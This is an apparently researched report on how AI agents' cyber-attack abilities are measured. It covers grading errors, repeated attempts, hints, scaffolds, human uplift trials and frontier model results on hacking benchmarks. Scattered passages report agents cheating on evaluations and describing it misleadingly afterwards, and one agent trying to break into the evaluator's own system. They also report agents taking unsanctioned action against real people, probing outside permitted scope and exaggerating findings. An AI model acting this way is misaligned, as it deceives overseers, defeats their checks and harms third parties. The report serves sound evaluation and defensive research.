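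Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable check. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

### Graders that reject valid work

Scoring errors can also make agents look weaker than they are. AISI once set up a cyber task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. An automatic grader would fail even an agent with all the necessary skill. The agent in that test tried to get into AISI's evaluation system and set off a security alert.

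Studies of agents doing tasks other than attacking websites give some idea of how common such errors are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a broken grader that understated performance by 28% in one part of OSWorld, a test of how well agents operate a computer.

A grader may also require details that the instructions never mentioned. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found a chart-reading task whose grader accepted "blue" but not "light blue". Flags largely avoid this problem because the agent only has to copy a string. CVE-Bench is more exposed to it because one of its goals is to modify a database "as much as possible", which doesn't specify how much is enough.

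Rules that are too strict have a similar effect. CAISI used to tell agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any information about the flaw. Human researchers would often download a program's source code and inspect it, but an agent that obeyed the old rule might not have. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the new rules allow agents to download and inspect source code but still prohibit looking up published attacks.

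### Checking a success

Yu and colleagues recommend not relying only on the process that produced an attack to judge whether it succeeded. A separate program can compare the raw output with the evidence the task requires. Random flags make this comparison easy and are almost impossible to guess. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none ever guessed correctly.

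A matching flag does not show how the agent got it, so the evaluator also has to define which methods count. CAISI now tells agents that they must use the described flaw and that causing the damage another way counts as a failure. In cyber tests, it lets them install software and visit approved websites but blocks the rest of the internet. This makes the tests less realistic, because actual attackers can search wherever they like, and a restricted test may understate what they could do with the same model.

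According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a test in July 2026.

Someone also has to read the trajectories to find out whether agents followed the rules, which takes a lot of work. More than 15 researchers spent four months on the about 1,500 logs that Peng and colleagues collected. Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluations now use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task, far too much for people to read.

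Evaluators therefore use language models to help review transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives three AI reviewers the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution, and combines their scores. People checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported.

That check is necessary because AI reviewers make many mistakes. Mohl and colleagues compared AI reviewers with human graders across several benchmarks. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the runs in which the humans found that the agent had access to the answer, but judging from the published figures, the humans agreed with only about four in ten of its warnings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%, and the humans agreed with about six in ten of its warnings. On CVE-Bench, the AI reviewers wrongly flagged nearly every run, probably because searching for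 hidden information is part of the task. The human graders could see the AI reviewers' verdicts, so the real agreement may be even lower.

People reading the same trajectory do not always agree either. In the trial set of 60 runs, the two members of Yu and colleagues' team who did the labelling agreed on whether there was mistaken verification in 82% of cases and disagreed on about 11 runs. Their kappa was 0.64, somewhat below the average for all nine causes. A third expert joined them to settle disagreements by majority vote. The paper gives no agreement figure for the more basic question of whether a run had succeeded.

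Some cases remain unclear. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that apparently came from its training data. Mohl and colleagues report that neither the AI reviewers nor the human grader could confidently say whether this was a leaked answer or a fair use of public knowledge. An attacker using the same model would also have had the key.

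## How results change with the model, the hints and the number of attempts

Even a correctly graded failure reflects the whole configuration tested: the model, the scaffold, the budget, the information given about the target and the number of attempts allowed. Changing any one of these can turn the failure into a success, and how much a change helps often depends on the others.

### Stronger models

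Bouchari and colleagues' simplest agent solved 9 of 30 XBOW challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5, so a stronger model can more than double the score in the same scaffold.

The audit by Yu and colleagues is less tidy. Their published percentages imply the following numbers of valid successes, each out of 60 runs.

| System | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 4 | 15 |
| PentestAgent | 6 | 19 |
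| EnIGMA | 13 | 12 |

Switching from GPT-4.1 to the stronger GPT-5.1 doubled the total from 23 to 46, but EnIGMA did not improve and went from the best of the three systems to the worst. An evaluator who used only EnIGMA would have concluded that the two models were about equally good at attacking, while one who used only PentestAgent would have found GPT-5.1 three times as successful.

Yu and colleagues did not test why EnIGMA failed to improve. It often drifted and misjudged evidence with either model, so flaws in its scaffold may have offset the benefit of better reasoning. With only 20 targets, chance could also have hidden a small gain, though probably not one as large as the other two systems showed.

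A stronger model can sometimes succeed with simpler tools. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulation of the Equifax breach, in which attackers used a published flaw that the credit agency had not yet patched. In two of five trials, the model stole all the simulated personal data using standard open-source tools instead of a custom toolkit. It recognized the flaw from memory and wrote the attack without looking anything up. This recall served the same purpose as a hint, but the model could not have recalled a flaw that nobody had published.

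### More attempts with the same agent

Fan and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from trying again. They ran the same deliberately simple agent 16 times on every target in three benchmarks, with each of four models: Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B.

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs on a task, the usual estimate of pass@k for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

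where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the record would all be failures. A task that the agent solves in four of 16 runs, for example, counts as 25% toward pass@1 and 73% toward pass@4. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

The table shows these scores, averaged over the four models. The last column gives the results of Fan and colleagues' own system, which revises the scaffold after failed runs and makes at most 16 attempts at each target.

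| Benchmark | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | Revised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 19.3% | 24.9% | 25.7% | 38.1% |
| AutoPenBench | 32.4% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day | 14.9% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| CVE-Bench, one-day | 18.9% | 27.0% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

Across the whole table, going from one attempt to four added 6.7 percentage points on average, but going from four to 16 added only 1.4.

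Luck explains little of Kimi-K2.5's zero-day results on CVE-Bench. The agent solved 18.3% of the 40 tasks on an average attempt, and it solved eight of them (20.0%) at least once in 16 attempts. If each attempt had offered the same independent chance of success, it would have solved 96% of the tasks at least once. It succeeded in about 92% of its attempts at the eight tasks it solved and failed all 512 attempts at the other 32.

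An agent that fails a task 16 times may still be able to do it. An agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts on average has a 72% chance of failing every attempt in a 16-attempt test. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

Stronger models also repeat some of their failures. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's September 2026 release, gives scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved about 96% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. It eventually solved nearly all the tasks it had failed the first time, so a single attempt would have understated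 its ability.

### Revising the scaffold

Fan and colleagues' system used the same models as the unchanged agent and no more attempts, but it solved 13.6 percentage points more of the tasks than that agent did in 16 attempts, averaged over all the benchmarks and models. The plateau in the table is therefore a limit of the unchanged agent, and the same models could solve more tasks in a different system.

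However, the system made its revisions on the same target it was trying to break into, and after each attempt it received the result of an automatic check for success. The unchanged agent started from nothing each time, so some of the gain may come from accumulated knowledge of the target, as in the cookie challenge. The system also made extra model calls to diagnose failures and write revisions, so an equal number of attempts did not mean an equal amount of computing.

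Changing the scaffold also changed which models looked strong. With the original scaffold, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 17 of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks and Qwen3-235B solved eight. With the revised scaffold, they solved 20 and 21, respectively.

More specialized scaffolds did not always help. With Kimi-K2.5 and four attempts, the simple agent solved 60.3% of AutoPenBench, while the benchmark's own agent solved 42.4% and a team of agents solved 39.4%. But on CVE-Bench without descriptions, a different team solved 35.0% and the simple agent solved 19.8%. Some of the team's advantage may come from a looser budget, because the teams kept their default settings while single agents were limited to 30 steps.

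Learning from failures did not guarantee an improvement either. Fan and colleagues also adapted ACE, a method from other fields that collects written advice from earlier attempts. It did worse than 16 attempts by the unchanged agent in ten of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and better in only three. The comparison may have put ACE at a disadvantage, because they describe its result in one place as pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) and in another as matching a budget of 16 attempts.

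### What a hint changes

An invented example shows how much one missing clue can matter. Suppose that an agent has to find the right input on a website, recognize the sign that its attack is working, and extract a secret. Its chances at these three stages are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so its chance of completing the attack is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

or about 8%. If someone tells the agent which input to use, the first chance becomes 1 and the agent succeeds 81% of the time. Making it perfect at extraction instead would raise the total only to 9%. The agent was good at most of the attack all along, but a score of 8% gives no sign of that.

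Whether repeated attempts can replace the clue depends on what the 0.1 means. If the agent has a fresh one-in-ten chance of picking the right input on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 74% of the time. If it always finds the input on one site in ten and never on the other nine, its score will rise only from 8% to 10%, however often it tries. Kimi-K2.5's rise from 18.3% to 20.0% on CVE-Bench without descriptions looks much more like the second case.

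When given descriptions of the flaws, Kimi-K2.5 solved 15 CVE-Bench tasks (37.5%) with 16 attempts at each, up from eight without them. Averaged over the four models, descriptions raised the score by about four percentage points with one attempt and by nearly 14 with 16 attempts.

A likely reason is that a description leads the agent to the right place, but the agent can carry out the attack there only some of the time. If the 15 tasks include the original eight, and the agent still solved those at the same rate, it succeeded in about 45% of attempts at the other seven. The calculation is rough because a description can also draw an agent away from an easier flaw, as Zhu and colleagues found with AutoGPT. Still, these agents were evidently less reliable in the later stages than the one in the example.

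Adding a description and revising the scaffold happened to help equally on average. Across the four models, the unchanged agent with a description and the revised agent without one both solved an average of 30.6% of CVE-Bench. Kimi-K2.5 solved 15 of the 40 tasks in each case, though the 15 may have been different. It solved 18 with both changes and eight with neither, so an evaluator who reported only the eight would have missed more than half of what the model could do under other conditions.

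Information can help an agent even when it isn't about the flaw itself. In 46 of the 291 failed runs that Yu and colleagues studied, the main obstacle was something the agent needed before it could attack, such as a login. An evaluator can remove that obstacle by supplying the login. Withholding it tests an additional skill, so the same agent can score differently on two tests of the same flaw.

### Focused and broad searches

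Even when evaluators don't describe the flaw, they give agents a strong hint by pointing them at a single vulnerable website. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compares this setup with a broader search. Wiz is a cloud security company, and Irregular tests AI models for security risks.

The agents attempted ten challenges inspired by real security failures, including incidents at a bank, an airline and a domain registrar. An experienced human tester had first solved every challenge to confirm that it was fair. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a scaffold that Irregular had optimized for capture-the-flag challenges. In mid-to-late 2025, all three models solved the same nine challenges.

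On three of the nine challenges, the models found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. At around $2 per run, each success on these three cost about $3 to $7 on average, including failed runs. Most of the others cost less than $1 per success. These figures leave out the cost of building the agent and of any person working with it.

Wiz Research and Irregular then gave the agents the web domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find flaws anywhere in it. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from one part of the domain to another, tested superficial problems and were less likely to pursue promising leads in depth. The human tester, in contrast, narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared.

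The broad search still had flags, so the agents knew what counted as success. When there were no flags, Wiz Research and Irregular saw agents report more false findings and exaggerate minor ones. Agents would probably do even worse on a real target, which has no flag and may not be vulnerable.

Two challenges show how an agent can fail at something technically simple. In one, a folder of files on a website was open to the public. The agents wrote their own lists of likely folder names instead of using standard tools, and when a list lacked the right name, they moved on to more sophisticated attacks and failed. In the other, which no model solved, the target's login details were exposed in the history of public code on GitHub. The agents kept attacking the site directly and never looked there. A single sentence of advice might have been enough for the agents to solve either challenge, but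 Wiz Research and Irregular did not test that.

They also describe a real investigation in which partial information seems to have misled an agent. A human investigator found three directories on a suspicious server and gave them to the agent. It spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on those directories, on the assumption that one of them had a complicated flaw, and found nothing. The human then searched a much larger list of possible addresses and, in about five minutes, found an administration page that still accepted its default login.

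This is only one case, and the comparison favors the human, who had watched the agent fail and did not start from the same three directories. But the failure resembles the one in the Zabbix run, where the agent spent its effort on a wrong idea about which product it was attacking. A clue that points to part of a website can make an agent less likely to search the rest.

### The strongest models in December 2026

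The models in most of these studies are now well behind the best. Fan and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and which generally trail the leading companies' systems. In 2025, the AI Security Institute put that lag at six to ten months on cyber tasks. It later measured smaller gaps but warned that open-weight models might not match the strongest systems' latest jumps in ability.

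The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of those jumps. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, simulates a company's internal network. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices, had experts review the security and did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

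*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. An agent with the limits of the earlier web tests, such as 30 steps, ten minutes or 75 cents, would almost certainly have failed.

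GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. Even that rate would be far above any in the studies of failure on realistic targets.

This result also depends on how the test was set up. The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so it did not test what members of the public could do with them. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. But the models had no internet access, which made the task harder than it would be for a real attacker.

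The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. According to Thesis9, the institute said the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a test shows only what a model managed in that setting.

OpenAI's own assessment matches the institute's. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in its risk framework. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can, with suitable tools and access, discover new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each stage. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI gives both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

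Other tests leave more room for improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These challenges use current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy was a hardened network, so the two organizations may be using "hardened" for different levels of protection.

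| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks in several stages) | 27% | 59% |
| Individual tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Individual tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Individual tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

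The stronger model's advantage varied greatly across kinds of task and almost disappeared for evasion. The difficulty levels are predictions, and they matched the models' results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones.

The number of attempts still matters with these models. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

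Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that this general-purpose model had become better at identifying software vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are therefore still separate skills in recent models. According to a later card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests, and Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in that card.

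### Tests that the best models have outgrown

Once a model solves nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer measure how much better the next model is. The XBOW challenges reached that point when the Mako system solved all of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, where scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum and hid Mythos Preview's large lead in developing attacks.

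Models have also begun to complete cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Another range, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. Success rates on Zero Energy do not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model's median run was nearly three times as fast.

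Epoch AI names ExploitBench and ExploitGym as newer benchmarks on which models could still score higher. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by noze, but it scored 39.0% on a version dated June to August 2026. The newer tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen less about them in training. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. OpenAI ran its most demanding cyber tests without the safeguards customers encounter.

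### Blind flaws and unusual inputs

None of these results isolates blind vulnerabilities or flaws in cookies and other headers. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines whether a model can find and exploit a path through a whole network. Irregular groups its results by difficulty and broad type of task. SRE-Bench covers compiled programs, and Epoch AI uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym to compare how well models exploit weaknesses in code.

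Constantin reports that the Astra models on Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its ranges. An agent needs the same habits to recognize an indirect sign of a flaw. The models also had to find a route that nobody had planted, so they were probably much better at choosing where to look than the agents that failed on single websites. But a successful run could have relied on flaws with plainly visible effects.

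High scores on the XBOW challenges leave the same gap, because an agent could fail all three blind SQL injections and still score 97%.

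## What a failed attack shows about the help AI gives attackers

Nearly all the agents described so far worked alone, but a real attacker can help an agent. Someone who knows little about websites might use a model to try attacks they previously lacked the skill for, and an expert might use one to work faster. Most of the failure studies address only whether an agent can break into a website by itself. Whether it helps a novice do so and whether it helps an expert are separate questions.

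Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes the usual way to measure it, a randomized controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that the two groups differ in skill only by chance, and then compare the results.

An agent that fails alone may still help an attacker a lot. In the three-stage example, one clue about which input to use raised the agent's chance of success from 8% to 81%. A novice who had that clue, perhaps from a published description of the flaw, could use the agent to carry out an attack they could never have managed themselves. The agent would only save time for an expert who would have succeeded anyway.

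According to OpenAI, a human working with an agent on vulnerability research normally directs the work, adds ideas, points the agent to a familiar part of the attack surface and keeps it out of dead ends. The last two would address two of the most common failures of unaided agents, which are searching in the wrong place and staying on a failing path.

Conversely, people with access to a model may fail at a task the model could do by itself, because they misunderstand its advice or stop too soon.

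### How much a series of failures rules out

Even for an unaided agent, a few failures are weak evidence. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
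| 3 | 63% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If an agent fails in all *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is close to 3 divided by *n* when *n* is more than about 30. The true rate may well be zero, but an agent whose rate equals the bound would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another *n* runs. Yu and colleagues ran each system only three times on each target with each model, so three failures don't rule out that an agent usually succeeds on that target.

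The calculation assumes that the runs did not all fail for the same underlying reason. If an evaluator sets up a target incorrectly and makes the attack impossible, 30 failures are no more informative than one.

The bound also applies to only one target at a time. Kimi-K2.5 failed all 16 attempts at 32 of the CVE-Bench tasks, which puts an upper bound of 17% on its success rate for each task. An agent with a 17% success rate would fail 16 times in a row on about one task in 20. Kimi-K2.5 could therefore have been capable of solving one or two of the 32, although the results as a whole suggest that it could not solve most of them.

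The bound applies only to the configuration tested. A new model or a larger budget needs its own runs before any success rate can be ruled out. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no model tested on its Scenario Evaluation Suite had solved any of it. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nine of the ten scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which is probably the same suite or a later version. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* also reports that models can now solve some private challenges that they once could not solve within the company's test limits.

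### Novices with chatbots, and then an agent

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

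Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. The challenges formed three multi-stage attack chains and covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The trial generally found no statistically significant increase in how often participants completed a whole chain when they had AI. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants.

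A result that is not statistically significant can still reflect a real effect. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and about half of them completed the chain. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points, so a true uplift of 18 points could easily fail to reach significance. On the harder chains, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, in which AI enabled many people who would otherwise have failed to complete the whole chain.

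The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. If they are right, an attacker may get useful help from a model that cannot finish the attack.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures may understate the benefit, because if AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would make the AI group look slower.

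Safeguards also hindered the participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of these people needed at least three follow-up messages. Because the models sometimes refused, the trial's results apply to ordinary users of those products but not to someone with an unrestricted model.

A month after publishing the trial, RAND published a very different result on the same challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model calls cost less than $20 in total. The human participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process hung.

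The later study used newer models and let them run commands themselves, whereas participants in the trial had used models as chatbots. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Some of the participants' failures probably came from having to turn a chatbot's advice into action, which an agent does itself.

Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete these challenges, but no novices took part in their second study. In at least one case, an agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. Even so, someone using an agent that needs so little direction no longer needs most of the skill the trial was testing, and the trial's failures gave little indication that this would happen.

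Evidence on who benefits most from AI is mixed. The larger gains among novices in the RAND trial suggest that AI may narrow the gap between weaker and stronger attackers. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite in NeuroGrid, a three-day contest on Hack The Box with 36 challenges. Experienced teams with AI agents did much better than experienced human-only teams, but less skilled teams did worse with agents than without them.

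According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the analysis covered 120 teams with AI and 958 without, all of which had attempted at least one challenge. Teams apparently chose which category to register in, so those with AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. RAND's random assignment avoids that problem, but its result for novices was too imprecise to be conclusive.

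### Professionals and agents on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with ten professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours. Lin and colleagues tested six existing agent systems and their own system, ARTEMIS, which they ran in two configurations.

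The score gave more credit for serious vulnerabilities and for technically difficult ones.

| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
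| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

One version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 beat five of them when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent.

Three other systems found nothing. Incalmo stalled while exploring the network, and Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. The same underlying models did not refuse when ARTEMIS used them, so the zeros for Claude Code and MAPTA reflect safeguards in a particular setup and do not measure how well the models could attack.

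Lin and colleagues contrast $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh overall. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether ARTEMIS with GPT-5 could use hints to find four vulnerabilities that it had missed but people had found. For each vulnerability, they tried five levels of hint, from a detailed description to just the name of the computer, with one run of up to two hours at each level. The agent found every vulnerability at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognizing vulnerabilities than carrying out attacks, which agrees with the hint results on other benchmarks.

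ARTEMIS found its target in only eight of the 20 runs, and more detailed hints did not always help. It found the one SQL injection only with the most detailed hint, but it found an exposed remote console when given just the computer's name and missed it with the most detailed hint. (The console results come from the paper's table, which the text contradicts by reporting that ARTEMIS found it with medium and high hints.) With one run per target at each hint level, such reversals could be due to chance, and a single failure puts an upper bound of 95% on the success rate.

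The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands through the remote console, which ARTEMIS struggled to use because it could not operate a graphical interface. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional gave up on because their browsers would not load it. A person working with the agent could have found both ways in, so we can't predict how well the two would do together from the failures of either one alone.

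The sample was too small for useful significance tests, and ten hours is short for work that usually takes one to two weeks. The university's technical staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results are better evidence about finding vulnerabilities than about getting past an alert defender.

### What people add to a stuck agent

*Beyond Automation*, published in November 2026, comes closest to directly testing how much AI helps people who already know penetration testing. It put 40 participants into 20 pairs, matched mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member used no language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network whose internal parts could not be reached directly from outside.

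The study also ran the same model by itself once, with the same time limit.

| | Without a model | With a model | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the participant with the model had both the higher score and more findings. The difference was statistically significant, unlike in the RAND trial. The newer model, its ability to act as an agent and the participants' experience could all have contributed. However, someone working without a model got the highest individual score, 158.

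The model alone found more vulnerabilities than the average participant in either group, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on one web application where it had found many flaws. One participant's agent stalled on that application too, until the participant told it to return to a different one. The agent then reached the internal network. Of the 13 participants using a model who reached the internal network, 12 entered through that second application.

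Participants sometimes contributed persistence rather than expertise. One participant's model reported that it had run out of attacks, but the participant asked it to explore more widely, and the model then got into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

*Beyond Automation* argues that people and models together made progress that was difficult for either alone. The comparison with people working alone is good evidence for this, but the comparison with the model alone is weak because it rests on a single run. Even if the unaided model had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the participants who used it, a single run would fail 35% of the time.

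The study also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Of the 159 who had used language models for this work in the past year, 37.1% listed misunderstanding the environment or the direction of attack among their most frequent problems, and 86.8% said a human still had to intervene at least sometimes. Choosing the wrong target is evidently a problem in ordinary use as well as in benchmarks, and people routinely correct it.

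### Reliability, cost and traffic

The evidence on failure is somewhat reassuring. An attacker who needs to get into a particular website by a certain date cannot rely on an agent that usually fails there. Failed runs also cost money, take up the attacker's attention, and produce requests that defenders can notice.

Money is the weakest part of this argument because the sums are small. Solving all of RAND's challenges cost less than $20, and participants in *Beyond Automation* each spent about 50 yuan, or roughly $7, on model use. Checking the results is a greater burden. Experts reviewed 411 possible findings from participants with a model and 139 from those without. They rejected a quarter of the first group and about a fifth of the second, so most of the extra work came from the larger number of findings. An attacker would face a similar job of separating real openings from false ones.

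How much protection the visible traffic gives depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of leading the defender to shut the attacker out. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker gets in first is

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 20%, the chance is 36%. It becomes 83% if a better model raises *p* to 50%. If nobody is watching, *d* is zero and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, however small *p* is.

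No study described here measures *d*. RAND's targets were passive, nobody monitored Zero Energy, and the university staff let suspicious actions through. *Beyond Automation* reports one result that suggests agents may be easy to notice. Participants with a model tried 505 times to probe systems outside the permitted area, while those without one tried eight times. Four people accounted for most of the 505 attempts, but 15 of the 20 participants with a model did this at least once, compared with two of the 20 without. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, which would show how much this probing matters.

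The more worrying interpretation is that failure rates understate the risk, because attackers choose the conditions. They can retry, look for easier sites and switch to a newer model. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking into any given website would fail 99% of its tasks on a benchmark. If it attacked 1,000 websites, it would break into ten on average, and the attacker may not care which ones.

Retrying has limited value for an attacker because many failures are not due to chance. In Fan and colleagues' tests, an unchanged agent gained little after its fourth attempt.

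Criminals already attack unpatched websites with conventional tools, and uplift includes only what AI adds to these attacks. Sperisen and colleagues reply that unskilled attackers used to depend on programs written by more skilled people, even for known vulnerabilities, and that an agent can now write and run such programs on demand. This could lead more people to attack sites that were already easy targets.

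The point about newer models is the hardest to answer. Defenders can use them too, and developers restrict access to the most dangerous abilities. But within months, RAND's hardest challenges went from almost impossible for its participants to taking an agent less than an hour. So a failed attack can be a poor basis for a security decision that has to last a year, even if it is good evidence about the model tested.

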